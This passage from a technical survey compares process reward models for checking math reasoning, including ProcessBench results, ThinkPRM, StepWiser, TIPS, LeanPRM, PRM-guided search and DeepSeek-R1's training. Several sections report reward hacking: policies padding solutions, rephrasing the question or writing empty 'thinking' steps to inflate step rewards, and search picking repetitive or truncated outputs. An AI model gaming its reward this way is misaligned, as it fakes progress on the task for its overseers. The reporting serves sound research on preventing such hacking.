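Ding and colleagues object that training of this kind mostly transfers a large model's ability to find errors to a smaller one. The objection has some merit, but the 7B PRM scored 12 points higher than the 72B judge that had filtered its data, so the continuations must also have contributed. They draw on the reference answers, which the judge didn't have.

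OpenAI's o1-mini was still well ahead, particularly on OlympiadBench, where it scored 87.2 and the 72B PRM scored 74.3. It writes a long chain of reasoning before giving a verdict, and later verifiers that do the same have replaced these PRMs at the top of ProcessBench.

In best-of-8, the 7B PRM scored 67.6% and the 72B PRM scored 69.3%, both finally beating majority voting. But when a stronger 72B model generated the solutions, the 7B PRM scored 69.9%, slightly below voting's 70.2%.

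A high F1 on ProcessBench also doesn't guarantee that a PRM will catch errors elsewhere. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that on PRMBench, another test of step errors, Qwen's 7B PRM accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but flagged only 30.7% of the wrong ones. They attribute this leniency partly to training data in which most steps are correct, as in PRM800K.

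### How to read a paper that reports only best-of-N

A good best-of-N result shows that a PRM helps to pick right answers, but not that it can find a mistake. Best-of-N is the right test for a developer who only wants help picking answers, provided that the paper compares the PRM with majority voting and with an ORM of similar size on the same solutions, and states how it combined the step scores. A tutoring program needs a PRM that can find mistakes, and the argument that process supervision rewards sound reasoning also depends on that ability. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a step-level score next to every final-answer score.

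This applies to the earlier studies too, since Lightman and colleagues and the Math-Shepherd team both judged their PRMs by final answers.

F1 also has a weakness. It treats missed errors and false alarms alike, so two models with close scores can behave very differently as filters. On OlympiadBench, for example, QwQ-32B-Preview found 61.4% of the errors and passed 54.6% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 57.8. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct found 38.7% and passed 92.6%, for an F1 of 54.6.

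Agrawal and colleagues prove that the two kinds of mistake have different costs in best-of-N. Let p be the share of good solutions and α the chance that a verifier accepts a bad one. If the verifier accepts every good solution and the system picks among the accepted ones at random, then as N grows, the chance of picking a good solution approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, that is 0.3/0.44, or about 68%, however many solutions the generator writes. A verifier that rejects some good solutions but never accepts a bad one has no such ceiling and only needs more samples. Real PRMs give graded scores and the system picks the highest, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but it does suggest that papers should report the two accuracies separately.

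*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* argues the opposite, that a PRM's ability to find the exact error is a poor guide to its usefulness. The paper repeats the best-of-8 test three times on three sets of problems, using ten PRMs trained either with labels from people, continuations or final answers, or without supervision. Their average scores all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 60.4% and Qwen's 7B PRM 60.6%, although their F1 scores on ProcessBench are 31.5 and 73.5.

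These results show that a PRM that is much better at finding errors may be no better at choosing among eight solutions. All ten PRMs scored well below the 69.1% that a perfect selector would have reached, so each missed many correct answers that were available.

### Whether the ranking has held up

Later work confirms that unfiltered continuation labels teach a PRM poorly to find errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares such labels, generated with seven different completers, with human labels on PRM800K. Agreement, measured as ordinary F1 on a scale of 0 to 1, ranged from 0.52 to 0.70, and larger completers did no better than small ones. A PRM trained on such labels scored 30.4 on ProcessBench. In a September 2026 comparison, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still ranks Qwen's 7B PRM first overall and concludes that step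 annotations "remain particularly important" for ProcessBench.

Several teams have since used cleaned-up automatic labels to match or pass the F1 of 56.5 from the PRM trained on PRM800K, so the lead of human labels is now less certain. *Noise-aware Learning* cleans the labels in two stages. First, a judge model checks whether each successful continuation succeeded only by explicitly correcting the step being labeled. If so, the continuation is counted as a failure. This change alone raised the F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. The PRM is then trained several times, and each time its own scores replace the labels that differ strongly from them, which raised the F1 to 57.4. Best-of-8 accuracy also rose, from 71.5% to 74.7% after the first stage and 75.9% after the second, so the two tests don't always conflict. However, that final accuracy only matches majority voting, which scores 75.8%.

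Ding and colleagues reached 59.1 without a judge model. They adjusted each label for how often the completer solves the problem from scratch, and used soft labels for the last steps before the apparent error, where the true error often lies. *FreePRM* (2025) reached 53.0 without step labels.

Such results can depend heavily on the models that produce the data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, applied Ding and colleagues' method to Math-Shepherd's solutions, with continuations from an older model, and got an F1 of only 29.1. Their own method needs only one label per solution. The PRM gives each step a probability of error, and a weighted average of these probabilities, with more weight on the higher ones, gives a score for the whole solution. Training compares this score with the label. With labels based on final answers, their method got an F1 of 40.2.

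Jia and colleagues also tried the method on PRM800K, after reducing the human labels to one verdict per solution, faulty or sound. It scored 64.3, close to a PRM trained on the full step labels, so marking the location of the error may add little. To imitate right answers with wrong reasoning, they then replaced 20% of the sound solutions with faulty ones still labeled sound, and the score fell only to 62.0. Most of the difference between 40.2 and 64.3 therefore probably comes from something other than the human verdicts on the reasoning, such as the solutions themselves or the base model, which also differed. They also chose the weighting that scored best on ProcessBench, which slightly inflates the 64.3.

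The choice of solutions may therefore matter as much as who labels them. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the human labels covered different solutions from those that the judge model and the completer labeled. The comparison therefore ranks datasets, and how much of the ranking is due to the labelers is unknown.

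## ThinkPRM and other verifiers that reason before they judge a step

OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat Qwen's PRMs at finding errors, checked the solution in writing before giving a verdict. Since 2025, several teams have trained PRMs to do the same. Researchers call these PRMs generative, and they call the older kind, which outputs only a number for each step, discriminative.

A discriminative PRM has to spot an error in a single pass through the network, however hard the step is, while a generative PRM can first redo the algebra in writing. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a verifier that doesn't reason outputs a list of verdicts $v_1, \dots, v_n$, one per step, and a verifier that does reason outputs a list of pairs $(\tau_1, v_1), \dots, (\tau_n, v_n)$, where $\tau_i$ is the written check of step $i$. The check matters because, as *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out, a model that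 prints only a plus or minus sign after each step is still a classifier, even though the sign is generated text.

### How ThinkPRM learned to write checks

The simplest generative PRM is a general model prompted to check each step, but this was unreliable in early 2025. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) had a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model judge 1,152 steps from PRM800K. It judged 78.6% of them correctly, less than the 88.8% it would have scored by approving every step.

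*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports other problems with prompted reasoning models. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, gave no usable verdict on 13% to 19% of hard solutions. In some checks the model repeated itself until it hit the length limit, and in others it solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution.

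Khalifa and colleagues fixed most of this with a small amount of training. They gave QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Qwen, problems and partial solutions from PRM800K and had it check each solution by writing a critique and a verdict for every step. They kept a check only if every verdict matched the human label and the text was no longer than 4,096 tokens. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which contained about 8,000 step verdicts and averaged 1,037 tokens each. To produce ThinkPRM, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on these checks, which took an hour and a half on one GPU.

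In one published check, ThinkPRM evaluates a solution in which the surface area of a 4 × 2 × 2 block stays at 40 after a unit cube is cut from a corner. It recomputes the 40 and at first treats the next step as possibly wrong. It then works out that the cut removes three unit faces and exposes three new ones, so it marks the step correct.

Khalifa and colleagues say that ThinkPRM uses only 1% of PRM800K's labels. That figure counts the labels for the checks they kept, but not the labels they used to reject the others. About a million tokens of QwQ's written reasoning provided further supervision. The saving in human labels is still very large.

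To get a score, Khalifa and colleagues let ThinkPRM finish its check, append the question "Is the solution correct?" and compare the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}.$$

If "yes" has probability 0.72 and "no" 0.08, the score is 0.9. This single score covers the whole solution, or the part written so far. The verdicts on individual steps affect it only because they appear in the text before the question.

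These scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them less useful for ranking. Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that once ThinkPRM marks a step wrong, it is more likely to mark later steps wrong too.

### ThinkPRM against a discriminative PRM

The main baseline was a discriminative PRM built from the same base model and trained on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels. On the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench, ThinkPRM-14B scored 87.3 and 85.7, up to eight points more than the baseline. The prompted base model scored 72.8 and 67.8.

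These figures apparently measure only whether the yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution is right, so their similarity to o1-mini's may be misleading. Random guessing scores 39.1 and 32.7 on this measure, far more than it could if the verifier had to name the exact step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists ThinkPRM-14B at 53.9 and 52.9 on the official score, and at 59.1 averaged over all four parts. That average is 2.6 points above the 56.5 of Qwen's smaller discriminative PRM trained on PRM800K.

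ThinkPRM also did better at helping to pick answers, though the tests were small:

| Test | Problems | ThinkPRM's lead over the discriminative PRM |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 subset, guided search (1.5B) | 100 | about 5 points |
| Graduate-level physics questions (14B) | 86 | 8 points |
| Programming problems (14B) | 200 | 4.5 points |

The eight-point lead on physics amounts to only about seven questions, but the results all favor the verifier that reasons. The leads on physics and code are interesting because both PRMs were trained only on mathematics. A model that checks by reasoning can presumably use what it already knows about physics or code, while a classifier has learned only what mathematical errors look like.

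The scoring rule may also have put the baseline at a disadvantage. Khalifa and colleagues used the baseline's score for the last step as the score for the whole solution. Zhang and colleagues had found that, for PRMs trained on correctness labels, this rule works worse than taking the product or the minimum of the step scores.

### Whether the lead holds at equal cost

ThinkPRM typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to check a solution. Duan and colleagues used an estimate of about 625 tokens per solution. At that length, if the generator and verifier are the same size, writing and checking one solution takes roughly as much compute as writing 2.6 to 9 solutions.

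Khalifa and colleagues compared ThinkPRM and the discriminative PRM on the same number of solutions, although ThinkPRM used more computation. They acknowledge this and consider it justified by the results. Their only test at an equal token budget was against the prompted base model, which ThinkPRM beat by 7.2 points on 200 ProcessBench solutions. Their experiments don't show whether ThinkPRM would still win if the discriminative PRM could choose among several times as many solutions. More solutions might not have helped the discriminative PRM much, since its accuracy on the physics questions dropped at 32 samples.

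Using even more compute for checking brings limited gains. Averaging four checks improved the small ThinkPRM's guided search by more than five points, but in a best-of-N test with the larger ThinkPRM, eight checks were about as good as four. Xiong and colleagues gained only 1.3 to 2.2 points on ProcessBench by voting over eight verdicts. They suggest that voting helps less with verdicts than with answers because a verdict has only two possible values, so wrong verdicts can't be spread across many values as wrong answers can. Disagreement between checks is also only a weak sign that a verdict is wrong. Given one right and one wrong verdict, the best uncertainty measure that Ye and colleagues tried was higher for the wrong one 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

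### StepWiser: reinforcement learning on continuation labels

Xiong and colleagues, at Meta and two universities, replaced the human labels with labels derived from sampled continuations. Their judge, StepWiser, reads a problem, the solution so far and the next chunk of reasoning, then writes an analysis and a verdict. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the chunk's continuation label. It is trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to the same input and reinforces those with above-average reward. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for a discriminative PRM trained on the same labels.

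Both the reasoning and the reinforcement learning contributed. With a slightly different labeling rule, the full method scored 60.5. Reinforcement learning without written analysis scored 47.9, and ordinary discriminative training scored 35.7. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, however, the analysis added only about two points, so it seems to help mainly when the model can already reason well. Labels that accounted for how a chunk changed the success rate worked better than Math-Shepherd's rule, which requires only one correct continuation and scored 53.8.

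The saving in human work came at a high price in computation. Labeling took about 14 days on eight GPUs and training another five.

### TIPS: rewarding only the verdict on the answer

Fan and colleagues trained a verifier without any step labels. In their method, TIPS, the model writes its reasoning, labels each step of the solution, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the model labeled the steps. GRPO applies the reward to the whole response, so it also reinforces any step checking that came before a correct prediction. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2.

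The gain came mostly from the written reasoning. A non-reasoning version of the model gained 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but 0.7 when it gave only labels. Better mathematical problem-solving doesn't explain the gain, because training the same model to solve problems slightly lowered its ProcessBench score.

Fan and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D whether the answer is right, and R what the model has picked up from reading the solution before it writes anything. If the verdict is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

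$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning carries about the steps. The right side combines how hard it is to guess the outcome from reading alone, the uncertainty due to wrong verdicts, and the uncertainty about the answer that remains once we know which steps are correct. So if the steps largely determine the answer, reasoning that leads to accurate verdicts must contain information about the steps.

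That condition gets weaker on hard problems. Assuming that every wrong answer comes with a wrong step, we can use ProcessBench's figures to estimate how much uncertainty about whether the answer is correct remains once we know whether the solution contains an error. Out of a possible 1 bit, about 0.1 remains on GSM8K and 0.7 on Omni-MATH. The reasoning model's score on Omni-MATH still rose from 59.4 to 80.0, so the bound explains only part of the effect.

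The method can also fail. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, the verdicts on answers kept improving while the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think the model found a shortcut to the outcome. This may explain why Xiong and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about outcome rewards. Their evidence included an earlier judge, RL-TANGO, which was built on the same Qwen2.5 model and scored only 43.9. Rewarding the verdict seems to work when the model is already fairly good at checking steps.

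A verifier can reach the right verdict and still explain it wrongly. Two annotators reviewed 60 checks by the non-reasoning version after training. It located the first error correctly in 47 cases, but explained the error accurately in only 38 of those 47.

### LeanPRM: step labels from a proof checker

StepWiser and TIPS both need a final answer that a program can check, and a proof doesn't have one. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) took its step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A Claude model wrote each proof in prose, paired every step with a formal version, and never saw Lean's response. Steps before the first one that failed in Lean count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect. A second model call tried to filter out failures caused by the formal version rather than by an error in the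 prose step. This produced 152,000 step labels on 10,634 proofs.

They then used GRPO to train two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one on these labels and one on PRM800K, for the same number of updates. Each test below has its own metric, so scores are comparable only within the same test.

| Test | Untrained | Trained on PRM800K | Trained on LeanPRM | Claude Fable 5.1, prompted |
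|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench (proofs from the same source) | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 78.3 |
| Hard2Verify (difficult proofs) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| PRMBench (planted errors) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.7 |

Lean's labels were better for proofs, and human labels were better for ProcessBench's shorter solutions. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that the ProcessBench result comes from different labeling conventions, since their labels penalize a true but unjustified step and ProcessBench often doesn't. They haven't tested this, and the difference could also come from the type of text, because they did not train a model on the same proofs with labels from another source.

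The pipeline's "correct" labels are more reliable than its "incorrect" ones. When Claude Opus 5 audited 99 proofs from the unfiltered data, it disputed one of the 52 labeled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect. A sound step can fail in Lean because the model wrote the formal version badly. The team then removed the types of failure that were mostly formal, but in the two largest types that remained, the audit still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

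### A PRM with no labels at all

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* goes further and uses neither step labels nor final answers. It inserts plus and minus signs after the steps of several solutions and measures the probability a language model assigns to each arrangement. A PRM then learns to choose the error positions that give the most probable signs. It averages about 48 on ProcessBench, against 37 when the same language model scores each solution separately. This PRM outputs numbers without written reasoning, and it remains well below the 56.5 that Qwen reached with human labels. A language model's probabilities alone therefore provide some useful feedback, but TIPS gained much more by adding reasoning and a check on the answer.

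### ProcessBench scores in late 2026

These are the eight highest average scores in the two most recent comparisons, from September and October 2026, with Qwen's 72B PRM for reference:

| Model | Type | Average F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | General model, prompted | 87.9 | Fan and colleagues |
| TIPS, 4B | Trained verifier | 85.2 | Fan and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General model, prompted | 84.9 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
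| Claude Fable 5.1 | General model, prompted | 84.7 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | General model, prompted | 84.5 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | Trained verifier | 83.0 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | General model, prompted | 80.3 | Fan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General model, prompted | 79.8 | Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues |
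| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Discriminative PRM | 78.3 | Fan and colleagues |

Specialized PRMs no longer beat a good general reasoning model prompted to check the steps, but the best of them roughly match it on ProcessBench while being small and needing little compute. Discriminative PRMs have fallen behind even small general models. An 8B Qwen3 model with no training as a verifier scored 79.5, slightly more than Qwen's 72B PRM. Large general models are still far ahead of the 4B verifiers on difficult proofs.

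Gaps of a point or two in this table mean little because the two teams used different prompts. Khalifa and colleagues tried three prompts with QwQ-32B-Preview, and its score on one problem set ranged from 40.1 to 65.4. Oddly, o1-mini, a model from 2024, still has the top score, and three newer Claude models are within half a point of each other. ProcessBench may be close to its ceiling, and many of the remaining "mistakes" may be disagreements with the annotators over what counts as an error.

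### What human labels are still needed for

Human step labels still made a clear difference to training in 2025. Khalifa and colleagues built a second version of ThinkPRM's data, keeping each check whose final verdict on the answer was right, regardless of how it judged the steps. This version had 128,000 checks, compared with 65,000 when they filtered with human labels, but the verifier trained on it was substantially worse at guiding search.

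TIPS has since reached a higher ProcessBench score without any human step labels. That doesn't prove its training signal is better than PRM800K's, because the two 4B verifiers in the table started from different versions of Qwen3. Human labels also remain useful in small amounts, as in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, which combines a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of outcome labels. But a team that wants a good verifier for mathematics with checkable answers no longer has to hire people to label steps.

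ProcessBench and IMO-GradingBench depend on human judgments, and a published example from LeanPRM-Bench shows what can go wrong without them. The theorem is that among 1,985 numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. There are nine such primes, so grouping the numbers by which primes appear an odd number of times gives at most 2⁹ = 512 classes. Two numbers from the same class multiply to a square, and any 513 numbers include such a pair. Step 5 of the proof can therefore keep removing pairs until at most 512 numbers are left, but the benchmark marks this step as the first error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues present the case as one that a LeanPRM verifier got right and all four commercial models got wrong.

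Yet the prose of step 5 is a sound argument. The error is in step 6, which identifies each pair by the square root of its product and assumes that different pairs have different roots. The pairs 2 × 18 and 3 × 12 both have a product of 36, so they share the root 6. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol marked step 6 as the first error, and the benchmark counted their answers as wrong. Lean checked only the formal version of the proof, so noticing that the label is in the wrong place requires reading the prose.

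## Step scores in search and reinforcement learning: why DeepSeek-R1 did without them

Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only to rank finished solutions. A PRM can also steer the generator as it writes, or supply the reward for training it with reinforcement learning. Both uses require more reliable scores. In best-of-N, an overrated step does harm only if one of the N solutions happens to contain it, whereas a search selects for such steps and a policy in training learns to write them. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave this as one of its reasons for training its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, without a PRM.

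### Searching one step at a time

Best-of-N finishes every solution, including those that went wrong in the second line. Beam search uses the PRM to drop weak solutions early. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested it on MATH-500 with a version of Google's PaLM 2. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, their procedure works like this:

1. The generator writes 16 candidates for the first step.
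2. The PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best four.
3. The generator writes four different next steps for each survivor, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. The scoring and branching repeat until the solutions are complete, for at most 40 rounds.

A vote weighted by PRM score then picks the answer from the 16 finished solutions.

Snell and colleagues first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, but even best-of-N could exploit its errors. They suspect this happened because the dataset's solutions, which GPT-4 generated, differ too much from PaLM 2's. They switched to Math-Shepherd's method, so their PRM predicts the chance of reaching a correct answer rather than whether a step is correct. This suits search, where the aim is to pick the partial solution most likely to succeed.

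With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-N. As the budget grew towards 256 solutions, the lead shrank, and beam search often fell behind. The result also depended on how hard the problem was for the generator:

| Difficulty | Beam search compared with best-of-N |
|---|---|
| Easiest two fifths | Gets worse as the budget grows, while best-of-N does not |
| Next two fifths | Consistently better |
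| Hardest fifth | Neither makes much progress |

Guidance from the PRM helps on hard problems because the generator rarely writes a correct solution unaided. On easy problems, most candidates are already fine, and further selection mainly favors quirks that the PRM scores highly. This may also explain why Uesato and colleagues, who used grade-school problems and 96 candidates per step, got slightly worse results when they selected steps one at a time.

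Some of the solutions the search selected ended in repetitive lines with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. This is reward hacking without any training, because the generator never changed and the search found outputs that the PRM scored too highly.

Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, which generates up to three further steps before scoring a candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but lookahead generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget, partly because looking three steps ahead counts as four times the generation. Snell and colleagues also suspect that a stronger search exploits the PRM more.

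*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces the problem to picking the highest of many noisy scores. If all candidate steps are equally good and the PRM's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, the top score will be about 0.10 too high on average among four candidates and about 0.23 too high among 64. Beam search repeats this selection at every step. The damage is greatest when the PRM scores one kind of step, such as empty repetition, far too high, because a wider search is more likely to find such a step.

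Snell and colleagues roughly matched best-of-64 with only 16 solutions by choosing the best search method for each difficulty level. However, they needed 2,048 solutions per problem to estimate its difficulty, and they left that compute out of the comparison. The fourfold reduction therefore requires a way to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

PRM-guided search still helps small models perform better. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using this kind of search came close to the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics test sets.

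### Why adding up step scores rewards padding

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to maximize its total reward. The usual total, counted from step t of an n-step solution, is

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for step i and γ is a discount that can make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and a PRM score of 0.9 for every step, a solution that needs only four steps earns 3.6. If the policy pads it out to ten steps by restating the problem and announcing what it will do next, it earns 9.0. Even ten steps that the PRM considers no better than a coin flip earn 5.0, more than the four good ones.

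Policies learn to exploit this. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to write only "thinking" steps, which its PRM scored highly, without solving the problem. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar failure. Each step's reward was a strong model's chance of solving the problem from there, and the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong model can solve the problem just as well from a rephrased question, so each rephrasing earned a high reward.

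### Taking the lowest score

*Stop Summation* replaces the sum with the minimum:

$$G_t = \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_n).$$

The four-step solution and the padded one now both earn 0.9, and an extra step can lower the total but never raise it. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.7, the first three steps get a return of 0.2, because each is the weak step or comes before it. In a training example from the paper, using the sum made thinking steps more likely, while using the minimum made every step of a flawed solution less likely, with the largest drop at the first wrong step.

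A policy can get a high minimum step score without finishing the problem, though. A single true but trivial step is enough, unless the PRM marks down unfinished solutions. The short solutions that Snell and colleagues found suggest that this is a real risk, so the minimum works best with a check on the answer.

### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Setlur and colleagues instead reward progress. Let $Q(s_h, a_h)$ be the chance of reaching the right answer after the policy adds step $a_h$ to the partial solution $s_h$. The reward for the step is its advantage, the change in that chance:

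$$A(s_h, a_h) = Q(s_h, a_h) - Q(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1}).$$

These rewards sum to the final chance minus the initial one, because the intermediate terms cancel. Ten padding steps that leave the chance at 0.6 therefore earn no reward in total.

Progress also helps in search. Suppose the latest step in one partial solution lowers its chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, while the latest step in another raises that solution's chance from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that uses only the current chance ranks the first higher, although its latest step was a bad one. Adding progress (the change in that chance) gives the first a score of 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and the second 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70.

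There is a catch in reinforcement learning. If Q measures the policy's own chance of success, rewarding progress produces the same update as rewarding the final answer, because standard algorithms already compute the policy's own advantages. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different model, which they call the prover. Each step then has the effective reward

$$Q^{\pi}(s_h,a_h) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h),$$

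where π is the policy, μ the prover, and α sets the weight on progress.

A good prover is neither too weak nor too strong. One simple option is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right, so a chance of Q becomes $1-(1-Q)^K$. If a step raises the policy's own chance from 0.10 to 0.30, different provers see very different amounts of progress:

| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
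|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Policy with 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Policy with 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With 32 attempts, the prover nearly always succeeds, so its results hardly distinguish useful steps from useless ones. In the search experiments, four attempts worked best. A prover can even be weaker than the policy. When the policy was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than using the policy as its own prover.

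Setlur and colleagues trained verifiers to predict this progress on MATH problems. Beam search with these verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. They report that it also used less compute, by a factor of 1.5 to 5 in the abstract but 5 to 10 in the results section, so the exact reduction is unclear.

In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards made the 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies more than 7% more accurate than outcome rewards alone, and they reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training. The gain was much larger than in Math-Shepherd, where step rewards beat the ORM by at most 2.4 points. The trained policies also solved some hard problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to better exploration, because progress rewards can reinforce useful early steps even in a failed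 solution, whereas outcome rewards penalize all its steps equally.

These rewards depend little on whether a step is true. Setlur and colleagues explicitly reject correctness as the target, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to the answer. If a false step makes the prover more likely to succeed, the policy earns a reward for it.

### PRIME: step rewards from a model that keeps learning

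Another approach gets step rewards from final-answer labels without sampling any continuations. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) starts with two copies of a language model and trains one of them to predict whether solutions are right. The score for a solution y is

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

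where $\pi_\phi$ is the trained copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the untouched one, $y_t$ the t-th step and β a constant. Training pushes the score up for solutions with right answers and down for the others. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits the total into one reward per step. If the trained copy considers a step twice as likely as the reference does, that step earns β log 2. A padding step that both copies consider equally likely earns zero.

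This applies the idea that Jia and colleagues analyzed, in which the step rewards must add up to a known total. *Free Process Rewards* trained such models on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and adding step labels brought no further improvement. But the test was best-of-N, which barely separated PRMs of very different quality in Qwen's comparison, so step labels might still have improved how well the models detected errors.

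Cui and colleagues used these rewards in PRIME, a 2025 method that combines them with the outcome reward and keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest solutions. This retraining needs no labels beyond the answer checks that the policy's training already produces. It should make reward hacking harder to sustain, because if the policy starts producing a kind of wrong solution that scores well, those solutions soon enter the reward model's training data labeled "wrong."

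PRIME still needs a second model in the training loop. It also needs a way to check answers, because it applies only to tasks with a right-or-wrong outcome, as *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek used a much simpler reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained a model called R1-Zero from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and a program rewarded those that had the right answer or, for coding tasks, passed test cases. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers.

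The training algorithm was GRPO, which compares solutions to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward for solution i, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

and every token in the solution gets this same value.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training updates. Its solutions became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although training did not directly reward any of this. The final R1 model, which was also trained on written examples and general tasks, scored 79.8%.

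### DeepSeek's reasons for setting PRMs aside

In a section on unsuccessful attempts, DeepSeek's researchers give three reasons why PRMs didn't work for them. They had relevant experience, since two of R1's core contributors, Peiyi Wang and Zhihong Shao, had also co-written Math-Shepherd.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper's first reason for not using a PRM is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. A published R1-Zero solution shows the difficulty. The model squares both sides of an equation, carries on for a while, then writes "Wait, wait" and starts again. PRM800K-style human labels stop at the first error. If a model makes a mistake and later repairs it, a PRM trained on those labels may give the whole solution a low score, and training would then discourage self-correction. A success estimate handles this case better because it depends only on whether the model can still reach the answer.

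The DeepSeek-R1 paper also says that it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, that automatic labels may be too poor, and that human labels don't scale. This was fair in January 2025, but verifiers such as TIPS, which are trained without human step labels, have since become much better at finding errors, at least for problems with checkable answers.

Finally, the DeepSeek-R1 paper says that a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking," and that retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek's researchers had seen hacking with other reward models. For general tasks, they trained R1 with a reward model based on human preferences, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in its second round of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to hacking.

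The section gives no figures for the PRM experiments, so readers can't tell how good the PRM was, how its scores entered the reward, or how quickly reward hacking set in. If the step scores were summed, for example, training would have failed for reasons that have little to do with the PRM's quality. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that PRMs are good at reranking solutions and can help guide a search. They conclude only that the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the extra computation, and they caution that their failures don't prove the approach can't work.

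### What R1's success does and doesn't show

DeepSeek-R1 shows that a strong base model can learn to solve hard mathematics problems without step rewards, as long as a program can check the answers. Anyone who proposes a PRM for this kind of training now has to show that it beats the answer check alone.

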